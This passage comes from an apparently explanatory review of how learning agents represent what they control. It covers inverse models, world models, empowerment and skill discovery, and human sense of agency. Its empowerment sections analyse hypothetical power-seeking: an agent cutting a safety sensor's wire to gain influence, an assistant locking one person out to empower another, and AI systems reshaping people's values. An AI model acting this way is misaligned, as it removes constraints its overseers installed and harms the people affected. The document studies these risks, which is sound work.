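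A fixed wall meets these conditions, but daylight that varies with the clouds does not. If daylight is part of the controllable state, that state no longer changes predictably. If it is part of everything else, it affects the controllable state through the switch. The inverse loss may still favour a feature for daylight, as in the earlier calculation, but the proof doesn't cover this case. Lamb and colleagues also point out that the conditions exclude continuous control and irreversible events, such as a robot getting permanently stuck.

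In another test, the agent's maze appeared next to eight identical mazes in which other agents moved at random. Some of the agent's actions sent it back to the start, which made exploration hard. AC-State used its learned codes to plan routes to rarely visited states and reached all 68 states of its own maze within 25,000 steps, while an autoencoder-based agent reached 20. However, the theorem's condition that the encoder use the fewest codes was hard to meet. With 70 codes available for the 68 states, the learned transitions still had an error of 4.4%, which disappeared only when 80 were available.

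### How long a gap is long enough?

The original proof assumed that K need not exceed D, the number of moves between the two states that are farthest apart. In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found that this assumption is mistaken. In one of their examples, an agent at junction *a* can take a long loop through *b* and *c* or a short loop through *d*, and both loops return to *a*. The agent has no choice anywhere else. The farthest states are three moves apart, so D is 3.

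With gaps of up to three steps, the encoder does not need to distinguish c from d. Starting from the junction, the agent can be at d after one or three steps and at c after two, so the length of the gap already determines which of the two states is possible. Four steps is the shortest gap after which the agent could be at either. If it is then at c, it must have taken the short loop first, and if it is at d, the long loop. Levine and colleagues prove that 2D² + D steps are always enough if some gap exists at which both states are possible.

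In worlds with a regular cycle, some pairs of states may never be reachable from the same state in the same number of steps. In the ring of six states, s1 and s4 are such a pair, because every move leads from an odd-numbered state to an even-numbered one or back. AC-State's objective therefore doesn't require separating them, whatever the value of K. Merging them is also consistent with Levine and colleagues' definition, since both actions switch between odd and even and the agent can't control which of the two it will be in at a given time. But a planner that used the merged codes couldn't tell whether it had arrived at s4 or at s1.

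If the agent could also stay where it is, two steps would be enough. From s2, it could reach s4 in two steps only by moving forward first, and s1 only by moving back or staying first.

In other cyclic worlds, merging states destroys information about control, because the same action can then lead from one code to several others. Levine and colleagues add a forward model that predicts the next code from the current code and the action, and train the encoder to make this prediction possible. In a maze designed to have a cycle, their method learned a usable encoder in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for AC-State. In the ordinary nine-maze test, both methods succeeded every time. Levine and colleagues describe AC-State's failures as edge cases, since the original limit of D steps is enough if the agent can stay put in at least one state.

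### The sensorimotor world model

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) returns to one-step inference but uses it for a different purpose. Its world model predicts the features of the next image instead of its pixels, so it doesn't have to model every visual detail. This risks *collapse*, where the encoder gives every image the same features, so the forward model's predictions are always right but the features are useless.

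Let z and z′ be the features before and after an action. A forward model g and an inverse model h share the encoder, and training minimises

L = E‖g(z, a) − z′‖² + λ · E‖h(z, z′) − a‖²

The actions are lists of numbers, such as distances moved, so squared error replaces the log-probability. The number λ sets the weight of the inverse loss.

If the encoder has collapsed, h receives the same input every time and can do no better than guess the average action. Suppose an action moves a dot horizontally and vertically by two independent distances, each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The best guess is no movement, which gives an average squared error of 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The error can fall below this only if the features carry information about the action. A lower error therefore rules out complete collapse, but not the loss of some controllable factors.

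The forward loss can replace the bottleneck in discouraging features that don't help h, but only if those features are hard to predict. A feature for an object that moves at random would not help h, and it would add to the forward loss because g could not predict it. A feature for a wall colour that stays constant during an episode would be easy to predict, so the forward loss would not discourage it.

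Ivashkov and colleagues first tested the method on images of coloured dots. The encoder had 64 features, and they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features vary most, to count how many dimensions it really used. With one movable dot, two directions accounted for almost all the variation. They then built four more worlds:

| World | Contents | Directions used |
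|---|---|---|
| Independent | Two dots that the agent moves separately | 4 |
| Coupled | Two dots that the agent always moves together | 2 |
| Distractor | One dot that the agent moves and one that moves at random | 2 |
| Combined | Two independent dots, a coupled pair and a random dot | 6 |

In each case, the number of directions matched the number of dimensions the agent could control. The coupled dots are like the lamp with a single button, and the encoder described them with one shared position.

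The count does not show that each direction represents one coordinate. In the world with one dot, the features mapped a grid of positions to a nearly square but rotated grid. They captured the space of things the agent could change, but their axes did not line up with the dot's position coordinates.

Another test used a triangle that could move and turn. The agent's actions controlled only some of these changes, and the rest happened at random. Ivashkov and colleagues trained a decoder afterwards to show what the features contained. The decoder produced a sharp triangle when the agent could control rotation, and a blur that averaged the possible orientations when it could not.

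### Planning with the learned features

An agent can use such a model to reach a goal shown in an image. It samples many action sequences, uses g to predict where each will lead, and keeps those predicted to end closest to the goal's features. After several rounds of refining these samples, it carries out the first few actions and plans again. Ivashkov and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks, using data from existing policies.

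On the most complex task, where a robot gripper moves a cube, their model succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for a model that prevents collapse by pushing the features towards a Gaussian distribution. The two models did about equally well on the other three tasks.

*CF-JEPA* gives reasons to read these results cautiously. It quotes higher scores published by the comparison model's developers. That model scored 74% on the cube task, 86% on a task with a two-jointed arm, and 96% on Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into position. The sensorimotor model scored 66% on the arm task and 83% on Push-T. The cube task is also a weak test of perception. The actions specify where the gripper should go, and a separate controller works out the movements, so the planner mainly needs to read the goal image. Completely blocking the current view of the robot did not change success rates.

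### What one-step inference loses

Results on Push-T show that information about a controllable factor can be partly lost. Ivashkov and colleagues trained simple networks to predict physical quantities from the features and scored the predictions by R². Linear networks scored 0.99 for the position of the agent's pusher but only 0.66 for the orientation of the block, compared with 0.93 for orientation with the Gaussian method. Two-layer networks raised the orientation scores to 0.88 and 0.99 respectively, so the features still held much of the information, but in a less accessible form.

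A likely reason is that the agent moves the pusher directly and the block only by contact. The pusher's movement is enough to reveal the action, so encoding the block does little to reduce the inverse loss, even though the task is to move the block. Ivashkov and colleagues suggest inference over several steps as future work, which might help because the block's position reflects earlier pushes.

The method also has trouble telling apart actions that have the same visible effect, such as pressing the disconnected power switch and doing nothing. If the effects are truly the same, the agent loses nothing by confusing the actions. But some effects become visible only later. Suppose two buttons both turn on the bulb, but one also starts a timer that turns it off after an hour. One-step inference wouldn't train the encoder to record which button the agent had pressed. An encoder that sees single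 images has a related problem, since one image of a moving ball doesn't show its speed.

### Distractors that go along with actions

The inverse loss rewards any feature that helps predict the action, whether or not the action caused it. In the earlier log of the resident's evenings, a feature for the television programme predicts the action perfectly and brings the loss to zero, while a feature for the badly wired bulb leaves a loss of 0.47 bits. An encoder with room for only one feature therefore minimises the loss by keeping the programme and dropping the bulb. A bottleneck makes the problem worse, because the bulb adds no information about the action once the programme is encoded.

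AC-State's guarantee does not cover this case because it requires the agent's actions not to depend on anything the agent cannot control. Random actions meet that requirement, but human demonstrations usually don't. AC-State can also violate the requirement when it plans with its learned codes, because a flawed encoder can let a distraction influence the actions it chooses. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own method, which is meant for data from unknown policies. Their dot worlds did not test the risk, because the dots moved at random, independently of the actions.

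Prominent distractors can cause trouble even without such a connection. *CF-JEPA* trained the models on images with coloured rectangles that slid along the edges without covering the task. With two rectangles, the sensorimotor model's success rate on the two-jointed arm was only 10%. *CF-JEPA* suggests that the arm gave the model little to learn from because it is thin and covers few pixels. On Push-T, the rate fell from 86% with two rectangles to 27% with 64. In TwoRoom, where the agent moves between two rooms, it fell from 98% with two to 46% with 32. Results varied widely between runs because the features collapsed in only some of them.

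### Sorting the world instead of discarding part of it

*CF-JEPA* divides the features into a controllable group and an uncontrollable group. It predicts each group from its own past, but only the controllable group's forward model also receives the action. An inverse loss applies to the controllable group, and an opposing loss trains the encoder to make the uncontrollable group useless for inferring actions. The planner uses only the controllable group.

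With two rectangles, this model succeeded 48% of the time on the two-jointed arm. It reached 57% on Push-T with 64 rectangles and 82% in TwoRoom with 32. However, the split has a drawback when the scene has no rectangles. On Push-T, the model succeeded 78% of the time without rectangles, compared with 87% with two. *CF-JEPA* attributes this to one of its losses, which forces both groups to carry information, so that when the scene contains nothing uncontrollable, information about the block ends up in the group that the planner ignores.

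This division would not help with the resident's log. Because the action can be inferred from the programme, the inverse loss would put the programme in the controllable group, and the opposing loss would remove it from the other group.

The Denoised MDPs of Wang and colleagues are stricter and keep only information that is both controllable and relevant to reward. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues report that their method identified every source of noise, while an earlier method that separates information by reward alone removed none. However, the model must learn to reconstruct the distractions before it can discard them.

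*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that the method overlooks uncontrollable factors that influence the reward. It also reports that the method's performance with distractions was moderate and varied more between runs. Whether the omission matters depends on the reward. It did no harm in the example of the curtain and the weather. But if a designer rewards the agent for a lit lamp only during a film and penalises it for using electricity, the agent needs to know whether a film is showing, although it can't change the programme and the programme doesn't affect the switch.

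*CausalDreamer* keeps all four combinations of controllability and reward relevance. Jha and colleagues started with a large world model pretrained on 200 simulated tasks and left its image encoder unchanged. Four new networks convert the encoder's output into four groups of features, one for each combination. The networks for the two controllable groups also receive the agent's last action, and a reward predictor uses only the two reward-relevant groups. A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original encoding from the four groups together.

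Jha and colleagues scored planning on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is an expert. On ten tasks from the training data, the average rose from 0.175 for the pretrained model to 0.199. On six altered versions of such tasks, it rose from 0.246 to 0.307. Scores rose when the background or an object changed and fell when the layout of a maze changed. In four new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than chance. The gains are small and start from a low baseline, and the paper reports no significance tests.

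They did test the division by reward, by changing only the background of two tasks. In the groups labelled irrelevant to reward, they found 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the features, compared with 44% and 46% in equal-sized parts of the original encoding.

*CausalDreamer* did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effect of the action, and its training objective does not ensure that they do. An inverse model has to recover the action from the features, but *CausalDreamer* gives the action to the controllable groups as an input, so they could simply copy it. The other two groups receive an encoding of the whole image, which already shows the action's effect, and no loss stops them from recording that effect. A counterpart to the background test could settle this by starting a simulator twice from the same state, taking a different action each time, and measuring how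 much of the resulting difference falls in the controllable groups.

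## What does an agent learn by maximising its influence?

An inverse model learns from whatever actions the data contain, so a badly chosen policy can lead it to learn poor features. An agent could instead maximise its empowerment by searching for the behaviour whose effects are easiest to trace back to its own choices. This search gives the agent skills as well as a representation. It can also give the agent a reason to acquire more influence.

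### Options measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of how good a situation is that would not depend on any particular task. They noticed that many things worth having give an agent more options. Othello players tend to do better when they have more moves available, and a person with more money can do more. Counting actions is too crude, however, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several. They therefore treated the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing n actions and receives it through its own sensor n steps later. Empowerment in state s is the capacity of this channel:

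E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

The maximum runs over every way of choosing the n actions. An effect counts only if the agent can sense it. A neurosurgeon might notice that a person can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the person's empowerment if the person never perceives the result.

Mutual information is symmetric, but capacity is defined for actions that the agent sets freely. These actions are interventions, so a confounder cannot inflate the result.

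In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) gives the example of an agent that can move up, down, left or right from the middle of a grid. Each move leads to a different cell, so the agent's one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) points out that whenever outcomes are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

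In a corner, two of the agent's four moves run into walls. Under the usual convention, described in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), such a move leaves the agent where it is. The corner therefore has three possible outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which the agent reaches by making the outcomes equally likely. If it chose the four moves equally often, it would stay put half the time, and the outcome would give only 1.5 bits of information about its choice.

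Now suppose that a strong wind carries the agent to a random neighbouring cell, whichever action the agent takes. Its next position is as uncertain as before, but knowing the action removes none of that uncertainty, so the agent's empowerment is zero.

| Situation in a large grid | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 9 outcomes, 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 6 outcomes, 2.58 bits |
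| Wind decides every move | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The same calculation for the lamp gives the agent 1.58 bits of empowerment at night, when pressing power, pressing colour and doing nothing have three different results. At noon the sensor disconnects the power switch, which leaves two results, or 1 bit. The flickering picture doesn't add to the agent's empowerment at either time.

### From capacity to skills

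Exact calculation of empowerment is practical only in small worlds, since four possible moves over ten steps already give more than a million action sequences. Using fixed sequences can also underestimate an agent's control. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) showed this with a grid where only left and right are safe on half of the cells, only up and down are safe on the other half, and a wrong move sends the agent to a trap. Because moves sometimes fail, an agent following a fixed sequence soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Empowerment calculated from fixed sequences was therefore very low in this area, and it fell as the sequences grew longer. An agent that looked before each move learned to reach many different places there.

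Gregor and colleagues replaced the sequences with policies that react to what the agent sees. A code z selects the policy, and later work calls each such policy a skill. For a starting state s₀ and a final state s⁺, the information to maximise is

I(Z; S⁺ | s₀) = H(Z | s₀) − H(Z | S⁺, s₀)

The last term depends on how well the final state reveals the skill, which the agent doesn't know in advance. It can train a network q to guess the skill, and this gives a lower bound:

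I(Z; S⁺ | s₀) ≥ E[log q(z | s₀, s⁺) − log p(z | s₀)]

The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities of the skills and the network's estimates, so better estimates tighten the bound. The network is an inverse model that infers skills instead of single actions. Selectivity, as Thomas and colleagues formulated it, is another lower bound of this kind. Belikov explains why inferring backwards is easier than predicting forwards. In the grid, only one action could have produced a move between two given cells, but a model of the agent's future has to cover all four neighbours.

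The expression in square brackets also serves as the agent's reward. In one experiment, Gregor and colleagues gave an agent 30 equally likely skills in a grid where a random push followed one move in five. If q gives the right skill a probability of 1, the reward is log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. At a probability of one half the reward is 3.9 bits, and at 1/30, which is chance, it is zero. When two skills end in the same place, q splits its probability between them and the reward falls, so training leads them to end in different places. After training, each skill led to its own small area of the grid.

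DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), a method from 2018, keeps the probabilities of the skills fixed. It also infers the skill from every state along the way, whereas variational intrinsic control uses only the first and last. According to *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018), DIAYN's objective discourages skills that differ only in the actions they take in a given state, so skills have to differ in the states they lead to.

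*Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) concludes that these rewards discourage exploration. When the agent enters a state for the first time, q hasn't yet learned which skill leads there, so log q is low and the agent receives less reward.

A related weakness is that mutual information takes no account of distance. Suppose an agent in a long corridor has two skills. If one moves a single cell to the left and the other a single cell to the right, the final state reveals the skill perfectly and the information is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit if the agent runs fifty cells each way. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replaced mutual information with a quantity that grows with distance. Their method trains features φ and a policy to maximise

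E[Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z]

while keeping ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart. The sum equals the total change in the features along the direction z. Since one step can change the features by at most 1, the short skills in the corridor earn at most 1 each and the long ones up to 50. With METRA, simulated four-legged and humanoid robots learned to move about in many directions from images alone, which Park and colleagues say no earlier unsupervised method had achieved.

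### A separate skill for each factor

Reversibly recoding the skills leaves mutual information unchanged, as does reversibly recoding the features, so these methods do not encourage a separate skill for each factor. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use a car to illustrate the problem. If every change of skill alters speed, steering and headlights at once, an agent will struggle to turn on the headlights without also changing the car's speed and direction.

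Their method, DUSDi, splits the code into one component per factor, z¹ to zᴺ, so that the agent can combine the components freely. It maximises

Σᵢ [I(Sⁱ; Zⁱ) − λ · I(S^¬ⁱ; Zⁱ)]

where Sⁱ is factor i and S^¬ⁱ stands for all the other factors. Each component earns reward for influencing its own factor and loses some for influencing the rest. Hu and colleagues keep λ below 1 (they use 0.1) because some factors can't change alone. A robot that uses one object as a tool on another has to move both.

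Suppose z¹ sets the lamp's bulb and z² sets its colour, each choosing between two values. In a second scheme, z¹ still sets the bulb, but z² determines whether bulb and colour match. Both schemes can produce all four states of the lamp, so DIAYN's objective is 2 bits for each. DUSDi's objective is 2 bits for the first scheme but only 1 bit for the second, where z² alone gives no information about the colour.

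This preference comes from the list of factors. If an engineer had described the lamp by its bulb and the match, the scores would be reversed. DUSDi assumes that someone has already divided the state into factors and learns skills to fit that division. In one environment, Hu and colleagues obtained the factors from images, but with a separately trained encoder that picks out objects.

When it is given the factors, DUSDi works well in simulation. On a scale where 1 means that each component affects only one factor, it scored 0.86 in a shooting game, 0.71 with ten separately controlled particles, and 0.83 with a household robot. A version of DIAYN with the same kind of code scored below 0.02 in all three. All scores are averages over three runs. DUSDi's skills also made it easier to learn later tasks that required controlling several things at once, but they helped little with a simulated walker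 that only had to move its body around.

### What an agent can do next, and how it got here

The network q normally serves only to compute the reward. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach studied it as a source of representations in its own right. They gave it two encoders, one for the starting state and one for the final state:

q(z | φ(s₀), ψ(s⁺))

The *forward representation* φ groups states by what the agent can do next. In a maze, two states that differ only in wall colour have the same possible futures, so they share a forward representation. The representation also stays the same if the game swaps the buttons for "jump" and "crouch", because the agent can still bring about the same outcomes.

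The *backward representation* ψ groups states by how the agent could have reached them. Suppose the agent arrives at a door that is open or locked with equal probability, whatever it did on the way. Seeing whether the door is open doesn't help identify which skill the agent was following, so both states have the same backward representation. Their forward representations differ, because the agent can reach more states when the door is open.

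Most skill-learning methods use a single encoder for both purposes. Bastankhah and colleagues showed in a small example that this can make different skills indistinguishable. Two end states offered the same futures but followed from different skills. Forcing them to share one backward representation reduced the agent's measured empowerment from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to zero.

### When the features leave out the picture

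Nothing so far prevents φ and ψ from copying the whole state. Bastankhah and colleagues therefore assume *minimal representations*, meaning that two starting states have the same φ exactly when they always lead to the same inference about the skill. The same rule applies to ψ and final states. They argue that existing methods come close to this without a bottleneck, because those methods use the network's prediction of the skill as features rather than an intermediate layer, which could hold any information.

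They then prove that at least one set of skills that maximises empowerment ignores every control-irrelevant factor. In the room with the lamp, no action affects the picture, so its future carries no information about the agent's skill. Reacting to the picture doesn't give the agent new ways to control the lamp either. If the screen is bright half the time, a policy that presses the switch only when the screen is bright has the same effect on the lamp as one that tosses a coin to decide whether to press it.

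But "at least one" allows for others. Suppose the picture alternates between bright and dark in a fixed rhythm. One pair of skills could keep the bulb on or off, and another could keep it matched to the picture or opposed to it. Both pairs carry 1 bit, because the final state of the room reveals which skill was used. However, telling "matched" from "opposed" requires a feature for the picture.

Bastankhah and colleagues add an assumption, *policy minimality*. Among policies that lead to the same distribution of future states, the agent uses one whose actions carry the least information about the current state. They conclude from this that both representations ignore control-irrelevant factors, provided those factors can eventually change from any value to any other. The assumption rules out needless reactions to the picture, but it doesn't seem to rule out keeping the bulb matched to the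 picture, because that skill leads to different future states from keeping the bulb on. This problem largely disappears if the picture flickers at random, since the final state then no longer shows what was on the screen when the agent acted.

### Which relevant factors survive

A useful representation must also keep everything that matters for control, and the forward and backward representations together do not always do this. In a counterexample by Bastankhah and colleagues, the agent is equally likely to reach states H and K whatever it does. From either state, one action always leads to J and another always leads to L. A third action leads to J with probability 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K. The skills that maximise empowerment never use this third action, because it only mixes the outcomes of the other two. H and K therefore have the same forward representation and the same backward representation.

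The agent can still reach J or L as well as before, since it could reproduce either blend by choosing at random between the two reliable actions. But it can no longer predict what the third action will do, which would matter if that action took less effort than the other two.

The backward representation alone separates all states that differ in a control-relevant factor when three conditions hold. The control-relevant part of the world must change without randomness, the objective must look a fixed number of steps n ahead, and for any two control-relevant states, there must be some state from which the agent can reach both in n steps. Maximising empowerment then gives every reachable outcome its own skill, so one can infer from the outcome which skill the agent used. In all 50 randomly generated five-state worlds that Bastankhah and colleagues tested, the inferences about the skill differed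 as much as possible for every pair of states.

The reachability condition fails in the ring of six states from the discussion of AC-State, where no state leads to both s1 and s4 in the same number of steps. It also fails for daylight. If daylight follows a fixed course, all n-step journeys from the same starting state end in the same daylight, so no starting state can lead to both a bright room and a dark one in n steps. The guarantee in effect covers factors the agent can change, but not uncontrollable ones that affect its control. The forward representation may still record daylight, because daylight determines whether the switch works, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

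### Tests with added noise

For larger worlds, Bastankhah and colleagues used METRA, which they treat as an empowerment method because later work showed that its objective is equivalent to one based on mutual information. They trained it on a point moving through a maze, a simulated four-legged robot, and images of a kitchen. They added random numbers or pixels to each environment. These varied smoothly over time and had no effect on anything else. They then changed one input at a time and measured how much the features varied.

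In all three, the features were at least about 1,000 times as sensitive to the true state as to the noise when measured by variance, or about 30 times when measured by the typical size of the changes. This held for kinds of noise that the maze agent had not encountered in training, and for much larger networks with no special pressure to discard information. Agents that learned tasks from these features also earned more reward than agents that worked directly from the noisy inputs.

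Like the white noise in the VizDoom test, this noise was unrelated to the agent's actions, so it was easy to ignore. Using only METRA also makes it hard to tell how much of the result is due to empowerment in general, because METRA's limit on how fast the features can change may help to suppress noise.

In another test, Bastankhah and colleagues trained AC-State on data from a maze with one added noise variable. The actions in the data were a weighted mixture of moves towards a goal and moves that followed the noise. When the actions were 95% independent of the noise, AC-State's features mostly left it out. They included more of it at 60%, and more still at 20%. This is the problem of the resident's log, and AC-State's guarantee explicitly excludes such data. An agent that maximises empowerment has the advantage of generating its own data, and it gains nothing by following the noise. But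 it has to be able to act in the world, so the method cannot help a learner that has only somebody else's records.

Keeping the relevant factors does not separate them from one another. In the maze, a linear formula recovered the horizontal and vertical coordinates almost perfectly from METRA's features, but the formula could combine several features to recover each coordinate. METRA's objective depends on the product φ · z, which stays the same if the features φ and the skills z rotate together. So if all directions of z are equally likely, the features (x, y) and a rotated version of them do equally well on the objective.

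### Having influence and seeking it

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that often go by the same name in other work. *Effective empowerment* is the information that a particular set of skills carries from a given starting state. *Potential empowerment* is the most information that any set of skills could carry from that state. In the paper's example, hikers who take different trails down from a mountain peak are exercising control, while a hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there is keeping control available.

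Skill-learning methods maximise effective empowerment, whereas an agent that seeks influence takes potential empowerment as its reward and moves to states where it is high. The resulting behaviours can be quite different. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that potential empowerment concerns what an agent could do, and that such an agent's actual choices are not the ones that would achieve it.

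Ji and colleagues describe potential empowerment as a radius:

E(s₀) = min_q max_p KL(p ‖ q)

Here p ranges over all the distributions of future states that the agent can bring about from s₀, and q is the distribution at their centre. The radius is larger when the range of futures is wider. In one grid world, the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top gives it access to extra areas. An agent that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the room. In another grid, with a narrow doorway between two areas, the best place for an agent with a long horizon was the doorway.

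Seeking influence can also produce useful behaviour that nobody specified. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, dropped a simulated one-legged robot so that it fell over. With empowerment as its only objective, the robot got up, settled into a crouch and kept its balance, because a robot lying on the ground can influence very little. On pendulum-balancing tasks, combining empowerment with the task's own objective worked at least as well as either alone.

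The worry is that the same calculation rewards an agent for taking control from whoever or whatever limits it. In the room with the lamp, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment at noon, but cutting the sensor's wire would make the power switch work again and raise this to 1.58 bits. Somebody may have installed the sensor for a good reason, but the formula does not include that reason. Skill learning does not entirely avoid the problem, because a lit bulb at noon becomes one more outcome for a skill to reach if the agent has enough steps to cut the wire and then press the switch.

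An agent with an ordinary task may behave in the same way. Ji and colleagues cite work by Turner and others showing that, under certain symmetry assumptions, optimal agents tend to prefer actions that keep many options open when their reward is uncertain. Such an agent values options because they may prove useful, whereas one that maximises empowerment values them for their own sake.

Ji and colleagues also tested how useful empowerment is for later tasks. They considered an agent that learns its skills first, then receives a random reward function and picks the best skill. In worlds with a finite number of states, and with rewards that favour no state in advance, its average reward is at least about half the information its skills carry, in nats. But more empowerment does not always lead to a higher average reward. In their counterexample, an agent can reliably reach either of two outcomes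 from one state, while from another it can aim for any of three but often misses. Its skills in the first state carry more information, but those in the second give a higher average reward.

In continuous worlds, an agent may have any number of skills that lead to distinguishable but almost identical places. Its empowerment is then unlimited, even though every skill earns nearly the same reward. Usefulness for later tasks is therefore only a partial defence of seeking empowerment, because an agent could gain a great deal of influence that doesn't help with any task it is later given.

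A designer can limit what counts as influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines empowerment with a sensor matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If the matrix selected only the lamp's colour, cutting the sensor's wire would not increase the agent's empowerment. But the designer has to know in advance which kinds of influence are harmless.

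### Maximising a person's empowerment instead

An alternative is to reward the agent for increasing someone else's options. Ji and colleagues note that recent methods use empowerment and its variants as objectives for assistants. These objectives are attractive because the assistant does not have to know what the person wants. If it repairs the lamp's bad wiring, the person's control over the bulb rises from 0.53 bits to 1 bit, whether they prefer light or darkness.

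However, the reward doesn't include the effects on anyone else. Suppose Anna sets the bulb, and Ben, who comes in after her, reverses her choice one time in ten. Anna's choice carries 0.53 bits about the final state, as it did with the bad wiring. Ben has 1 bit of empowerment because he acts last and can set the bulb however he likes. If an assistant that maximises Anna's empowerment locks Ben out, Anna's rises to 1 bit and Ben's falls to zero. This can happen without any malfunction or ill will, because the assistant earns more reward even though Ben loses more than Anna gains.

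Maximising the sum of the two people's empowerment would prevent the harm in this case, since locking Ben out lowers the total from 1.53 bits to 1. It can still lead the agent to take everything from one person if enough others each gain a little. Computing the total also requires a model of what every affected person could do.

People do not always want more options. Someone who boards a train can reach fewer places in the next ten minutes than someone who stays on the platform, so an assistant that maximises a person's options over a short horizon would have a reason to delay the passenger. A longer horizon might fix this example, but many worthwhile choices, such as spending savings on a house, close off other options for years.

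Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI system that serves people's intentions can also change those intentions, so designers should make preserving human agency a separate objective. In their simulations, AI systems that could affect people's values drastically changed those people's goals, even when other influences were ten to a hundred times as strong. They suggest fixed limits on how far an AI system may influence values. They also acknowledge that modelling the future agency of many people would take a lot of computation.

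Potential empowerment would not change under this kind of influence. Suppose a person has four options, and an assistant's advice leads her to take the same one every day. Her potential empowerment is still 2 bits, because it depends only on what she could choose. Her effective empowerment would fall to zero, because her actual choices carry no information. But it would also be zero for someone who had freely settled on the same option every day, so neither quantity distinguishes a person the assistant has steered from one who has made up her own mind.

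## How can a learner tell changes it caused from other changes?

An agent may know that a switch controls a lamp without knowing whether its own action just turned the lamp off. Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, argue that robots need a sense of both the changes they can cause and the changes they have caused. Most of the methods described so far deal with what an agent can change, rather than with attribution, which means determining whether the agent caused a particular event that has already happened.

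Suppose the bulb is on, the agent presses the power switch, and the light goes out at that instant. The switch works 90% of the time, but a power cut would also put the light out, and on a calm night the chance of one at that moment is 0.05. The light therefore goes out with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905 after a press and 0.05 after a no-op. If power cuts are independent of the switch, and a press never keeps the light on, the probability that the press made the difference is

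(0.905 − 0.05) / 0.905 ≈ 0.94

On a stormy night, when the chance of a cut is 0.5, the same calculation gives (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.95 ≈ 0.47. At noon the sensor disconnects the switch, so the result is zero. An agent that learned only that the bulb is controllable could not distinguish these three cases.

### The comparator account

People also misjudge which events they caused. The encyclopedia entry *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) separates the fact of agency (who did what) from the sense of agency (the experience of controlling an event) and from later judgments about responsibility. The experience can be wrong. Some patients with frontal lobe damage reach for nearby objects but experience the movements as involuntary, and some patients with psychosis feel that they control events they do not influence.

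The best-known explanation is the *comparator model*, which began as a theory of how the brain controls movement. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed an early version to explain why the world seems to stand still when our eyes move and the image sweeps across the retina. He proposed that the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict the sweep, then subtracts that prediction from what the eye receives.

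Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, explain the modern version with a light switch:

1. A person wants the light on, and an inverse model works out the necessary hand movement. (This inverse model starts from a desired result, whereas the ones discussed earlier start from two observations.)
2. The brain sends the command to the muscles and a copy of it, the *efference copy*, to a forward model.
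3. The forward model predicts that the light will come on.
4. The brain compares this prediction with what the person senses. A match produces the feeling of having caused the change, and a mismatch weakens it.

The efference copy exists only if the person issued a command. This could explain why people found it much harder to recognise their own hand on a screen when someone else was moving their fingers for them, a result that Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius describe in *A match does not make a sense*.

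### What a match leaves out

The comparator model has strong support as a theory of movement control, but whether it also explains the sense of agency is disputed. Haggard describes two difficulties. The first is that the comparison outputs zero when everything goes as predicted, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. A cook who makes a soufflé, for example, enjoys the taste instead of cancelling it. The second is that people also work out afterwards what they did. In experiments where pressing a key causes a tone, people perceive the key press as happening slightly later than it did, closer to the tone. When the tone was very likely to follow, this shift occurred even on trials without a tone, so it must have come from prediction. When the tone was less likely, the shift occurred only if the tone sounded, so the tone altered people's perception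 of an action they had already taken.

Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of agency for movements*, object that the evidence for the model comes from the sensory effects of moving one's body, not from more distant events. The lamp is one of these more distant events. Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, review conflicting results on whether people are more sensitive to disturbances of their movements or of the outcomes. In their own experiment, 40 people threw a virtual ball while the program sometimes altered either the displayed movement or the ball's path. People's confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well in the two conditions. But people whose confidence tracked their accuracy well in one condition didn't reliably show the same ability in the other, which may mean the two judgments rely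 on different processes.

Schreiner and colleagues tested whether the feeling of control requires a prediction from the motor command. In two experiments with 16 people each, participants moved a pen towards a target on a screen without seeing their arm or the cursor. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. People reported more control whenever the target turned green, almost regardless of where the pen had gone. If the feeling depended on a prediction from the motor command, people who had missed should have felt less control when they saw green. The data favoured an explanation based on goals over one based on predictions by a factor of more than 10⁹⁰.

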